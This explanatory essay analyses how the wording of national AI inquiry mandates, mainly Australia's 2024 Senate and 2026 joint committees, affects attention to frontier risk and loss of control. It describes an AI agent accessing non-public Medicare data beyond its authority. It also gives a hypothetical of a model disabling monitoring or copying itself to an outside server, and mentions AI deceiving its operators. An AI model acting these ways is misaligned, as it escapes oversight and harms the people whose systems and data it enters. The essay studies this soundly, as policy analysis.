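# Adoption and safety framings in the mandates of national AI inquiries

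## What an inquiry's mandate does, and how its effect can be tested

Parliaments and governments hold inquiries to gather evidence on a subject and report on it, usually with recommendations. From 2022 to 2026, legislators, ministers and appointed panels in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Canada held inquiries into artificial intelligence (AI). An inquiry normally starts from a written mandate, or terms of reference, which sets out what it is to examine and report on. Some AI mandates concern adoption, meaning how businesses and public services can take up AI and what the country stands to gain. Others list particular harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. A few concern safety, meaning whether the most capable AI systems are dangerous and whether people can keep them under control.

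The wording of an inquiry's mandate may affect which risks it examines. A committee told to study productivity may hear from employers and economists and never consider whether an AI system could escape its operators' control. But committees can go beyond their terms in several ways, and one that ignored this risk in 2022 may have done so simply because few politicians were talking about it then. Separating the effect of the wording from other causes requires knowing what a mandate can formally do and using a fixed method to record what each inquiry paid attention to.

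### Who writes the terms

The Australian Senate creates a select committee, a temporary body for one subject, by a resolution that fixes the committee's membership, terms of reference and powers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Senate Committees*. The Senate's permanent committees also depend on the chamber to refer subjects to them. The Parliament of Australia's *Committees*, a chapter from the Senate's manual of practice, says that a committee's own staff commonly draft the terms on its instructions, the chair gives notice of them, and the Senate agrees without debate. Pressure on the chamber's time has made debates on references uncommon, but when they happen, the speeches are a useful guide to what a reference's supporters meant by it.

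Select committees in the UK House of Commons have more freedom. The House gives each committee a standing remit, usually the work of one government department, and the committee chooses its own inquiries within it. It then publishes a call for evidence, which invites written submissions and lists the questions it wants answered. The House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* (2016) treats the "main themes of inquiry" in that announcement as the terms of reference, so the mandate and the call for evidence are often the same document.

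Ministers also write terms of reference. Under section 5 of the UK's Inquiries Act, *Setting-up date and terms of reference* (2005), the minister must set a statutory inquiry's terms before it formally begins, must consult the person who will chair it, and may amend the terms later in the public interest. In some systems, ministers can also refer subjects to parliamentary committees. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Referral of matters for inquiry*, most inquiries in the House of Representatives come from the House or a minister, but committees often seek a reference or negotiate its wording. A minister cannot withdraw a matter after referring it.

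American practice is looser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate*, committee members and staff discuss a hearing's scope and expected outcome while planning it and choosing witnesses, and chairs have broad discretion over how it runs.

The people who draft an inquiry's mandate often also choose its witnesses and write its report, which complicates any claim that the mandate shaped the report. When a mandate focused on adoption is followed by a report with the same focus, the wording may have steered the committee, or the committee may have written its existing aims into the mandate.

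### How binding the terms are

A statutory panel in the UK can exercise its functions only within its terms of reference. However, the government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005) confirm that it may make recommendations even if the minister did not ask for any.

Parliamentary committees also work within their terms, but they largely decide for themselves what those terms cover. Erskine May's *Orders of reference* (2019), from the standard guide to procedure at Westminster, says that the order appointing a Commons select committee defines the scope of its work, and that the committee decides how to interpret that order. The House may widen or restrict this scope by a formal instruction, or amend the original order, under the rules in Erskine May's *Instructions*.

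An inquiry's scope can depend on how its chair interprets the mandate, as a British case unrelated to AI shows. In July 2003 the government asked a judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate "the circumstances surrounding the death of Dr Kelly". David Kelly was an official and weapons expert who had spoken to a BBC journalist about the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons. Several public figures argued that the inquiry's terms required, or at least entitled, Hutton to ask whether the intelligence in the dossier was reliable enough to justify war. Hutton (2004), in *Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly*, concluded that a question of "such wide import" fell outside the terms. He did examine the allegation that the government had put a claim in the dossier while probably knowing it to be wrong, because that allegation had drawn Kelly into the controversy. The word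 "circumstances" could have been read to include the larger question, which was excluded because Hutton interpreted the word more narrowly.

An inquiry's terms of reference also affect the evidence it receives from outside. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) tells people to include only information relevant to the terms of reference, and warns them that a committee need not accept a submission as evidence. At Australian Senate hearings, the chair must take care that every question is relevant to the inquiry. If a witness objects that a question is not relevant, the committee normally settles the point in private, under the Parliament of Australia's *Parliamentary privilege resolutions relevant to witnesses before Senate committees*. In New South Wales, a witness on oath can face a month in jail for refusing to answer a "lawful question", which generally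 means a question of fact relevant to the terms, according to the Parliament of New South Wales' *Committees*.

Many mandates end with a catch-all clause. One Parliament of New South Wales inquiry, into how universities govern themselves, listed nine specific topics and then a tenth: "Any other related matter". Such a clause lets a committee justify taking up an unlisted topic but doesn't require it to, and the committee must still read "related" broadly enough to include the topic. An inquiry into AI in small businesses could use such a clause to hear about AI systems that resist shutdown, if someone on the committee wanted to.

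### Four ways to frame a mandate

An adoption framing focuses on the uptake of AI, its economic opportunities or national competitiveness. An invented mandate with this framing might read, "To inquire into how the nation's businesses can take up AI and raise their productivity."

A harm-list framing names particular harms or rights: "To report on the effects of automated decisions on privacy, discrimination and access to a remedy."

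A safety framing makes the danger of advanced AI the subject of the inquiry: "To consider whether the most advanced AI systems can remain under human control, and what powers government needs to ensure it."

An incident framing covers only the causes of a particular event and the response to it: "To establish how an AI agent entered the payments agency's network in March, and whether the agency responded properly."

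Real mandates mix these. The opening words determine the class, because the listed items usually fall under them. In "the adoption of AI, including (a) skills, (b) bias and (c) security", bias and security are presented as aspects of adoption, so the mandate has an adoption framing. Where the opening is neutral ("to inquire into artificial intelligence"), the predominant kind of listed item determines the class. A catch-all clause does not affect the classification, since it would fit any of the four classes.

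The rule is crude, because one item far down a list, such as "(g) risks from highly capable models", could affect the inquiry's evidence more than the whole opening sentence. Such an item does not change the mandate's class, but it is recorded as a mention of the risk. But because the rule is mechanical, nobody can class a mandate according to how the inquiry turned out.

### Frontier risk and loss of control

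Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from those models, including loss of control and the help they could give someone building a weapon or mounting a cyberattack. The governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 made a similar distinction. Their declaration attributed substantial risks to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate.

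An agreed official definition of loss of control is harder to find. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the UK's technology department how it defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister's reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave no definition and did not address whether other departments shared one. It described models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", said that many experts take seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control, and listed research under way at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. An earlier answer, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was worded almost identically. In July 2025 RAND, a research organisation that the government had commissioned to study the problem, had recommended a clear, shared definition.

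The International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 summit commissioned, is the better source. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that loss of control in the 2026 edition covers scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control". The security association ASIS International adds from the same edition that regaining control can be expensive. Loss of control can therefore be taken to mean that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. This excludes a malfunction that an engineer fixes by restarting the program.

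The 2025 edition, as the House of Lords Library summarises it, distinguished passive from active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing AI systems properly because they trust automated decisions too much, cannot follow them, or feel competitive pressure to automate. Active loss of control happens when an AI system undermines oversight, for instance by deceiving the people who run it.

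This distinction matters for adoption mandates. Suppose the terms cover "harms arising from the adoption of AI". They would include passive loss of control, which comes about when organisations hand over too much to AI, but they may not include active loss of control. A developer could train a new model, test it on its own machines and set it to work on its own code. The model could then switch off the monitoring software or copy itself to an outside server before any customer had bought it or any public agency had installed it. Any harm would arise from development rather than adoption. A determined committee could reply that the developer had "adopted" its own model, or could rely on a catch-all clause, but the ordinary meaning of the phrase excludes developers' internal work, where some of the danger arises. According to Computer Weekly, the concerns in the 2026 international report include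 dangerous capabilities going undetected before a model is deployed.

### Five stages of consideration

A risk can appear in an inquiry at five points: the mandate, the written evidence, the hearings, the report and the recommendations. At each point it can be absent, mentioned or examined. A mention is a passing reference with no follow-up. To count as examined, the risk needs sustained treatment, such as a listed item in the mandate, a submission largely about it, a line of questioning, a section of the report or a recommendation of its own. Loss of control is scored separately from other frontier risks because a committee may examine AI-assisted hacking in depth without ever asking whether the AI could act on its own initiative.

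Take an invented Select Committee on AI in Industry, with six months to report. Its score for loss of control might look like this.

| Stage | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | "To inquire into the opportunities for businesses in adopting AI, including productivity, skills, privacy and bias, and any other related matters" | Absent |
| Written evidence | Of 180 submissions, six raise loss of control, two of them at length | Examined |
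| Hearings | A computer scientist brings it up; one member asks one question and the session moves on | Mentioned |
| Report | One paragraph, in a chapter on public trust | Mentioned |
| Recommendations | Fourteen, none of them on the subject | Absent |

The mandate's adoption framing did not stop people from submitting evidence about loss of control. The committee paid less attention to the subject in its hearings and left it out of its recommendations. If no one had submitted evidence on it, the same omission would have suggested a much earlier cause, perhaps that researchers had read the terms of reference and concluded that the committee was not interested.

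The scores measure attention, not agreement, so a committee that hears the case for worrying about loss of control, weighs it and calls the risk remote still counts as having examined it. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library described experts as disagreeing about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk, so dismissing the risk after weighing the arguments is a legitimate result. A safety framing puts the danger of advanced AI into the mandate by definition, so only the scores at the four later stages can provide evidence that framing works.

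### How wording could narrow the evidence

A mandate would first affect who chooses to submit evidence. The University of Sussex's *How to work with select committees* advises academics to use the relevant questions from the call for evidence as their headings. A call with questions only on skills and investment will therefore bring in submissions on those subjects, and someone who studies deception in AI models may find no heading to write under. Committees can also rule a submission irrelevant after it arrives, or simply not use it, which would have the same effect and leave less of a record.

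The mandate's wording can then affect who is invited to hearings. Senate committees in Australia normally pick witnesses from among those who made submissions, and Commons committees often do, so a narrow batch of submissions tends to produce a narrow list of witnesses. Both also invite others to fill gaps in the evidence, but people notice a gap only if they expected the subject to be covered. This is one reason committee staff matter, since they read the submissions and brief the members. The wording seems to have the least influence on what members ask, at least in the Commons, where the 2016 guide warned witnesses not to expect a committee to keep to the lines of questioning it had indicated beforehand.

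A committee may base its report's chapters on the items in its mandate. A risk that matches no item then has to be covered in a chapter about something else, as happened with the paragraph under "public trust" in the invented case.

The time horizon in a mandate and the deadline can also narrow an inquiry. Terms limited to "current uses of AI" leave out dangers from future systems without anyone having to rule on them. The Hutton inquiry's terms included the word "urgently", which the judge took as a duty to work quickly. When an Australian Senate committee has too little time to seek written submissions, it relies on hearings, and the choice of witnesses becomes "of paramount importance", according to the Senate's manual. Unsolicited evidence on a risk the terms don't list then has almost no way of reaching the committee.

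### What else could explain the result

The simplest alternative explanation is the date of the inquiry. Loss of control became a more respectable subject in British official life over a few years. The declaration on AI safety came in November 2023. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke publicly of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and the House of Lords debated that warning in January 2026. If the date explains whether an inquiry takes up loss of control, late inquiries should do so whatever their terms, and early ones should neglect it even under broad terms. The clearest comparison is between inquiries that ran at the same time under differently worded mandates.

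An incident could produce a sharper jump, but it can also change the mandate's wording, because a government may order an inquiry into the event itself. The effects of the incident and the framing are then hard to separate. An incident halfway through an existing inquiry is more informative, because if the questions change in the following weeks while the terms stay the same, the terms cannot be the reason.

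Committee members bring their own interests to an inquiry. The Senate's manual lists the chance to pursue "special interests" among the benefits of committee work, and one persistent member can put a subject on the record under almost any mandate. If members' interests explain why loss of control comes up, the same few people should raise it in one inquiry after another, and their colleagues should rarely take it up.

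Government policy is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it can produce both the mandate's wording and the inquiry's outcome. A minister who wants growth from AI will tend to write an adoption mandate, appoint a chair who shares that aim and send officials to give evidence supporting it. The mandate's framing would then predict the report very well while having little effect on it. Parliamentary committees are less exposed to this problem, though a committee that shadows a department tends to follow the department's agenda. One test is to compare a minister's review with a parliamentary inquiry held in the same country at about the same time. If both have adoption mandates but only the parliamentary inquiry discusses loss of control, who ran the inquiry explains more than the mandate's wording.

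## Australia's Senate inquiry into adopting AI, 2024

In March 2024 the Australian Senate dealt with two proposals for an AI committee within eight days. It voted down an opposition motion for a committee on the opportunities and risks arising from AI, then agreed to a government-backed one on the uptake of AI in Australia. The new Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence received 245 public submissions and made 13 recommendations that November, none of which mentioned frontier risk. The wording of its terms of reference may help explain this omission, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the committee went well beyond its listed items on jobs and copyright.

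### The defeated motion

On 26 February, James McGrath, a senator from the conservative opposition Coalition, gave notice of a motion for a joint committee of both houses on the "Opportunities and Threats Arising from Artificial Intelligence". He later withdrew the notice, according to the Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024). He seems to have replaced it with a milder version, since the *Voting Record* on independent senator David Pocock's website shows McGrath moving on 18 March for a joint committee on the "Opportunities and Risks" arising from AI. The governing Labor Party and the Greens defeated the motion, and Pocock abstained.

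In a media release the same day, *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence* (2024), McGrath accused both parties of sticking their heads in a bucket of sand. He described AI as a severe threat to Australia's sovereignty, national security and job security, but also compared it to the steam engine and looked forward to the jobs and productivity it could bring. His list of threats did not include AI systems escaping human control, so the motion's defeat should not be counted as the loss of an inquiry into AI safety.

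The title of McGrath's proposed committee was broader than the terms the Senate adopted on 26 March. The committee would have studied risks arising from AI, wherever they came from. The adopted terms use the more neutral word "impacts" and cover only those arising from the uptake of AI in Australia. That left little room to examine dangers inside a foreign developer's laboratory.

The parties seem to have cared more about who would run the inquiry than about this difference. On 18 March McGrath also gave notice of a Senate-only committee with eight members and an opposition chair. The successful motion, moved on behalf of Labor's Tim Ayres, the Greens' David Shoebridge and Pocock, created a committee of six with a government chair and reserved the deputy chair for a Green, minor-party or independent senator. McGrath tried and failed to amend it to give the opposition the deputy chair. The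 Australian Senate's bulletin records no attempt by him to change what the committee would study. The Coalition eventually got a joint committee, and Andrew Hastie (2026) welcomed the government's support for it that August.

### The terms, item by item

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Terms of reference* begin with the "opportunities and impacts for Australia arising out of the uptake of AI technologies". Those opening words give the mandate an adoption framing. Seven items follow, and three of them are mainly about gains:

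- Item (a) covers recent trends and opportunities in developing and adopting AI, in Australia and overseas, with particular attention to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).
- Item (d) covers ways of adopting AI that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth, with health and climate management as examples.
- Item (e) covers opportunities to foster a responsible AI industry.

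The terms of reference use the word "opportunities" five times and "risks" twice. Even item (g), on the environment, includes both AI's impacts and opportunities for limiting them. Only item (f) uses the word "threats", referring to those generative AI poses to democracy and public trust.

Item (b), the main risk item, covers "risks and harms arising from the adoption of AI", and its examples are bias, discrimination and error. In all three, an organisation uses an AI system that treats someone unfairly or gets something wrong. The item does not mention AI-assisted bioweapons, although the word "including" before the examples leaves it open to other risks.

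Item (c), on emerging international approaches to mitigating AI risks, gave a researcher on frontier risk more scope because it is not limited to adoption or to Australia. Less than five months earlier, Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety from the UK's 2023 summit, and an inquiry into international approaches could hardly leave it out. A witness could therefore reasonably raise frontier risk under this item, though it concerns what other governments were doing about risks and does not name the risks.

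The terms have no catch-all clause, but they introduce the seven items with "including consideration of", which makes the list a set of examples. The committee could therefore take up an unlisted subject if it counted as an impact of AI uptake in Australia.

The committee read its terms of reference broadly. No item mentions employment or copyright, yet the committee wrote a long chapter on workers and the creative industries, and six of its 13 recommendations come from that chapter. Its final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 2024), also covers automated decision-making, where a computer system makes or assists an official decision. Some of these systems contain no AI, but the report treats the whole subject as "broadly understood as engaging the inquiry's terms of reference". On that reading,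 the committee could have covered frontier risk too, had enough senators wanted to. On the scale used for all these inquiries, frontier risk and loss of control are both absent from the mandate, although it did not exclude them.

### Submissions and hearings

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence asked for written submissions by 10 May 2024, a little over six weeks after the Senate created it. It held six days of hearings between 20 May and 11 September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. It was due to report on 19 September, but on 17 September the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could consider any effects of generative AI on the American presidential election, which fell under item (f), a risk named in its terms of reference. An interim report in October made five recommendations about AI in elections. After the American vote,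 the committee concluded that AI appeared not to have had a significant effect on it.

Federal departments, the Law Council, universities, business groups and technology companies made submissions to the inquiry. The list of abbreviations in the committee's final report also includes several trade unions and organisations for voice actors, authors and screen producers. Witnesses at the hearings included the Human Rights Commissioner and a Google product director.

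AI safety groups also took part, despite the inquiry's adoption framing. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity, explained in its submission how the country could establish an AI safety institute, a public body that would evaluate advanced AI systems, promote research on frontier safety and work with foreign counterparts. It also proposed changing Australia's biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which someone might otherwise order to build a dangerous pathogen. The Existential Risk Observatory, Ready Research and the researcher Peter Slattery also made submissions that the committee cited in support of an oversight body.

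The organisations were less independent of one another than their number suggests. Greg Sadler was both the chief executive of Good Ancestors Policy and the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, which made its own submission. People who organise to influence AI policy will probably answer any call for evidence with "artificial intelligence" in its title, so the wording would be more likely to deter an academic with no campaign behind them. Outside the safety groups, the IT company Infosys and a national research centre on automated decision-making also supported a safety institute or similar body.

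The safety groups also spoke to the senators in person. Sadler gave evidence on 16 August, and Harmony Intelligence, a start-up, made an opening statement. Australians for AI Safety (2024) described the company's work as measuring and reducing large-scale risks from advanced AI, including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control.

Google's product director for responsible AI, Tulsee Doshi, appeared on the same day as Sadler, which gave senators a chance to put the safety groups' concerns to a company that builds frontier models. The exchanges in the committee's report are instead about the companies' use of data. Senators asked Google whether it trained its AI on users' emails, and later asked which of 28 listed products had supplied training data. They asked Amazon about recordings from its Alexa speakers, and the company confirmed that it used a limited number of them. Meta confirmed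 that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but would not answer questions about private messages. The committee devoted ten paragraphs of its chapter on risk to these questions and the companies' evasions, and recounted no questions there about what the models might be able to do.

Frontier risk first lost prominence here. Submissions had discussed it at length, and at least one witness asked for an institute to address it, but when the committee considered the big developers, it focused on their data and conduct.

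### Frontier risk in the final report

The committee discussed frontier risk mainly in the first two chapters of its report, which cover definitions, risks and regulation. The other four chapters cover building an AI industry, work, automated decisions and the environment. The table shows how five terms appear in the first two.

| Term | Where it appears | Whose view it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontier" | A definition; a four-paragraph passage with its own heading; summaries of government policy; the conclusions on risk | The committee, the government, and people who answered an earlier government consultation |
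| "Catastrophic" | The heading of the same passage; a quotation from the Bletchley Declaration; a government list of AI's possible harms; the conclusions on risk | Good Ancestors Policy (which quoted the declaration), the government and the committee |
| "Existential" | One quotation on types of AI risk, apart from the name of the Existential Risk Observatory | The Law Council |
| "Safety institute" | One sentence in a passage about auditing AI systems | Witnesses and submitters |
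| "Loss of control" | Nowhere; the nearest phrases are "evading human control" and "issues of control" | The committee's definition and the declaration |

None of the 13 recommendations contains any of these terms.

The Law Council used "existential" for concerns about what it means to be human and how people relate to machines, not for human extinction, which is what AI safety researchers usually mean by existential risk. A simple word search for the term would therefore be misleading.

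The committee defined frontier models in strong terms, as general-purpose systems with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security. It gave four examples: designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. The passage on frontier AI in the next chapter repeats this definition. The passage's other three paragraphs describe the Bletchley Declaration and the commitments that, according to Good Ancestors Policy, Australia had made by signing it. The committee did not discuss how likely any of these dangers were, or whether Australia was keeping its commitments.

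The committee's own conclusions left out an earlier example of AI risk, evading human control. The committee wrote that frontier models may pose "severe threats to public safety and global security", but the only example it kept was designing chemical weapons. It then called preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" a key consideration for regulation. Both statements are about people misusing AI, so they do not cover a system that acts against its developers' wishes. The committee gave no reason for the omission, which may simply have resulted from shortening a list.

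The idea of a machine with its own aims does appear in another of the committee's definitions, that of artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-like ability across many kinds of task. The committee explained the term partly by saying that people would recognise it from films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, a comparison unlikely to encourage readers to take the subject seriously.

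The mandate's influence is easier to see in how the committee arranged its chapter on risk. The first heading after the introduction, "Bias, discrimination and error", is copied from item (b) of the terms. Privacy, which isn't in the terms, got 14 paragraphs, and frontier models got four. So the terms explain where the chapter starts, but not how the committee divided its attention after that.

Frontier risk narrowly qualifies as examined in the report because it has its own heading and a place in the conclusions. The report only mentions loss of control, and neither topic appears in the recommendations. The proposal for a safety institute had the clearest chance of becoming a recommendation because it was specific and had several supporters. The committee noted their support in one sentence, cited them in footnotes, and did not return to the idea in its conclusions.

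### General-purpose models as a "high-risk use"

One recommendation would nonetheless have applied to frontier models. In September 2024, during the inquiry, the government published a paper proposing ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing systems during development and after deployment, telling people how AI products work, and making someone accountable for the risks. The government offered three ways to make these law: amending existing rules sector by sector, passing a framework law with related amendments, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy.

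The committee chose the single Act in its first recommendation. In its second, it recommended that the law identify high-risk AI through both principles and a list of examples, because a fixed list might miss new uses and general principles might leave businesses unsure whether the law applied to them. Third, it recommended that the list include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

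The committee's reasons for this were mostly complaints about the companies:

- They were not open about their models.
- They already had enormous market power and a record of resisting regulation.
- They had taken copyrighted work and personal information without consent.
- They had avoided the committee's questions.

It also cited the breadth and scale of the models' possible applications, the closest it came to an argument based on what the technology can do. It did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It wrote that its concerns about the companies had "only intensified" after it dealt with them directly.

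The recommendation might still have reduced frontier risk, whatever the motive. Frontier models are general-purpose models under the committee's definition, so they would all have counted as high-risk, and their developers would have faced testing requirements before release. The government had also cited catastrophic harm, "such as via weaponisation", as a reason for preferring preventive rules.

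But the fit is poor. As the committee summarised it, the testing was meant to ensure that systems "perform as intended" and meet suitable performance standards. A model can perform as intended and still help someone make a chemical weapon. The committee did not specify the standards, so it is unclear whether developers would have had to look for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. The recommendation also set no threshold for capability, so a modest language model that sorts customer emails would have had the same label as the world's most powerful system. Most of the companies concerned are overseas, and an Australian law could most easily reach them when they supplied a model to Australians, which would be too late to prevent any harm during development.

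The recommendation therefore counts as covering frontier models but not as attention to frontier risk. Someone who read only the list of 13 recommendations might wrongly conclude that the committee had made an argument about frontier risk.

### The dissent and the additional comments

McGrath sat on the committee with his Coalition colleague Linda Reynolds. In their *Dissenting report*, they called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted policy to protect cyber security, national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without getting in the way of AI's economic opportunities. McGrath had said much the same in March. The two senators commented on all 13 recommendations but made none of their own, so McGrath, who had sponsored the more threat-focused motion, finished the inquiry without a national security proposal for the government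 to answer.

The Australian Greens, whose senator Shoebridge was deputy chair, praised the inquiry but found it "a little disappointing" that the majority had not recommended an overall strategy to bring Australian regulation into line with places such as the UK, Europe and California. They also criticised its focus on high-risk AI. The government eventually answered the Greens' recommendations under data centres, AI adoption, workers, copyright and automated decisions, but none under safety.

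Pocock was the exception. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, he wrote that the committee had heard "strong evidence" of the need for a national AI safety centre. He also recommended a ban on AI in election material before the next federal election, which again belongs under item (f). He had sat through the same inquiry as his colleagues, under the same terms, which he had co-sponsored, but he thought the evidence for a safety centre deserved more than a sentence. His comments are good evidence that the choice of members mattered. They also show the limits of one member's interest, since he did not get the proposal into the majority's recommendations.

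### The government's response

The Australian Government (2026) responded on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting them one by one, and centred its response on the National AI Plan it had released in December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe.

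The government disagreed with the committee on regulation, saying that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, workplace safety, discrimination and other subjects would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. In its response, it did not commit to the committee's first recommendation, a single AI Act, or to a legal category of high-risk AI that would include general-purpose models.

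The government did, however, fund an Australian AI Safety Institute, which the majority had not recommended. It provided A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute's tasks include monitoring and testing frontier models, advising ministers and regulators, and working with an international network of similar bodies. It will not be a regulator, and the government's response gives it no power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests. The government included this plan in the part of its response that covers two of Pocock's recommendations and the majority's first three.

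Crediting the inquiry with the safety institute would be too generous, because Australia had already promised at the 2023 summit to develop safety research and ways of evaluating frontier AI, and the government could have reached the same decision without a Senate committee. The outcome still counts against the idea that a mandate's framing carries through to policy. The inquiry was about adoption, but it recommended a law, which the government did not take up. The government then created a safety body that the inquiry had not recommended.

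In its response, the Australian Government reported the Department of Home Affairs' view that AI will almost certainly amplify existing national security risks and may create unknown ones. It said the department was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and that the government was preparing for a possible AI-related incident, which it would manage under its general crisis framework. The response did not use the phrase "loss of control".

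## Australia's joint parliamentary committee on AI, 2026

On 20 August 2026 both houses of the Australian Parliament created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a mandate mostly about the economy, national security and existing law. Three weeks later OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had breached a web portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. By 12 October the committee was urging the prime minister to place independent experts inside AI companies. Because the breach became public only after Parliament had set the mandate, their effects on the committee are easier than usual to separate. The breach seems to have mattered more, though the mandate was broad enough to let the committee respond to it.

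### A mandate no longer limited to uptake

The Coalition proposed the committee. Labor and the Greens had defeated its earlier motion for a joint committee in March 2024, but this time the Labor government agreed. In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the Coalition wrote that the committee would explore AI's impact on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards. It would also examine the adequacy of existing laws, the effects on communities and the importance of data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data. Lawyers at Clayton Utz described the terms of reference similarly. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) added in *From patchwork to playbook* that the committee had to examine copyright, including the use of Australian creative and media work to train AI models.

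Webb and colleagues count 13 listed areas, while a petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp gives 14. The extra one may be a closing catch-all clause, in which case the difference would not affect how the mandate is classed.

Productivity, competitiveness and living standards are economic subjects and fit an adoption framing. Copyright and effects on communities fit a harm-list framing. Data sovereignty and the adequacy of existing laws could belong to either. National security is harder to place, because it can mean protection from an AI-assisted attack or less dependence on foreign technology companies. Three of the four impacts listed first in both descriptions are economic, so the mandate best fits an adoption framing, though a weaker one than in 2024. Neither description lists frontier risk or loss of control, so both were apparently absent from the mandate.

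The 2026 mandate still left more room for frontier risk than the 2024 one, which covered only the uptake of AI in Australia. If an American company's unreleased model enters an Australian government website during testing, that is plainly an impact of AI on national security, even though nobody in Australia has taken up the model.

### The order of events

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) gives most of the dates for the breach and its disclosure.

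| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gains access to non-public Medicare statistics |
| August | OpenAI learns of the breach |
| 20 August | Parliament creates the committee |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the government by writing to a public email address |
| 14 September | Written submissions close |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |
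| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence in Sydney |
| 12 October | The committee sends its early advice to Albanese |
| 10 November | The government proposes an AI safety regulator |
| By 24 November | The committee publishes its final report |

Parliament cannot have written the terms in response to the Medicare breach, because the government did not learn of it until three weeks later. Most people who sent written evidence could not have known about it either, since Albanese announced it at least a week after submissions closed and less than two weeks before the hearing on 6 October. The written evidence therefore mostly shows what people wanted to tell the committee before the breach became public.

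Politicians had reasons besides the Medicare breach involving OpenAI's agent to think about AI safety that year. Webb and colleagues reported on 24 August that the government had already announced an Office of AI and mandatory national standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. South Australia had announced a royal commission on AI. In an August JWS Research survey cited by Pearlman, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. A committee reporting in November 2026 would probably have recommended some kind of safety rule even without the breach.

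The incident explains the committee's choice of rules better than its mandate does. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wrote in its October letter that the breach, and the delay in disclosing it, demonstrated the need for robust safeguards to protect Australian data. Its proposal for experts who would report incidents from inside AI companies directly addresses that delay. The subjects listed in the mandate would not have led the committee to this idea so quickly.

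### What the companies told the committee

The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to Australia for the inquiry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately, even if it had only partial information. The company was also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 to look for other breaches. It would monitor new models more closely during training, which, according to Xinhua, would let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. Kwon said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards,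 Dave Orr, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

A company was now explaining to an Australian committee how it would stop a model during development. This was a large change from 2024, when senators mainly questioned technology companies about their training data.

The hearing counts as an examination of frontier risk, since an AI agent had entered a government system without permission and members questioned OpenAI, the company responsible. It less clearly counts as an examination of loss of control. The agent acted outside its authority, and OpenAI did not learn of the breach for weeks, but there was no report of anyone trying to stop it and failing. Kwon described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". In Pearlman's account of the hearing, most of the discussion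 is about notification and monitoring. Faster notification would help the owner of a breached website, but a government could receive every notice on time and still not know whether a developer could control its next model.

### From the letter to the final report

The committee's letter to Albanese contained more than six pages of suggestions. Xinhua and The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) describe these:

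- Independent experts should work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents.
- Security agencies should get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.
- The government should immediately review the protections on its own data repositories.
- Australian creators should control the use of their work in AI training and receive payment for it.
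- The government should invest more in critical AI infrastructure.
- Parliament should have a continuing inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation quickly.

The first two proposals concern frontier safety. Both would let people outside a company learn about a model before its release, which the 2024 committee's recommendations did not clearly provide for. The early access proposal would apply only to companies that train models in Australia. A developer could avoid the condition by training elsewhere, and its AI agents could still reach Australian websites. The condition's strength therefore depends partly on how well Australia attracts AI investment, because companies that badly want to train there would be more likely to accept it.

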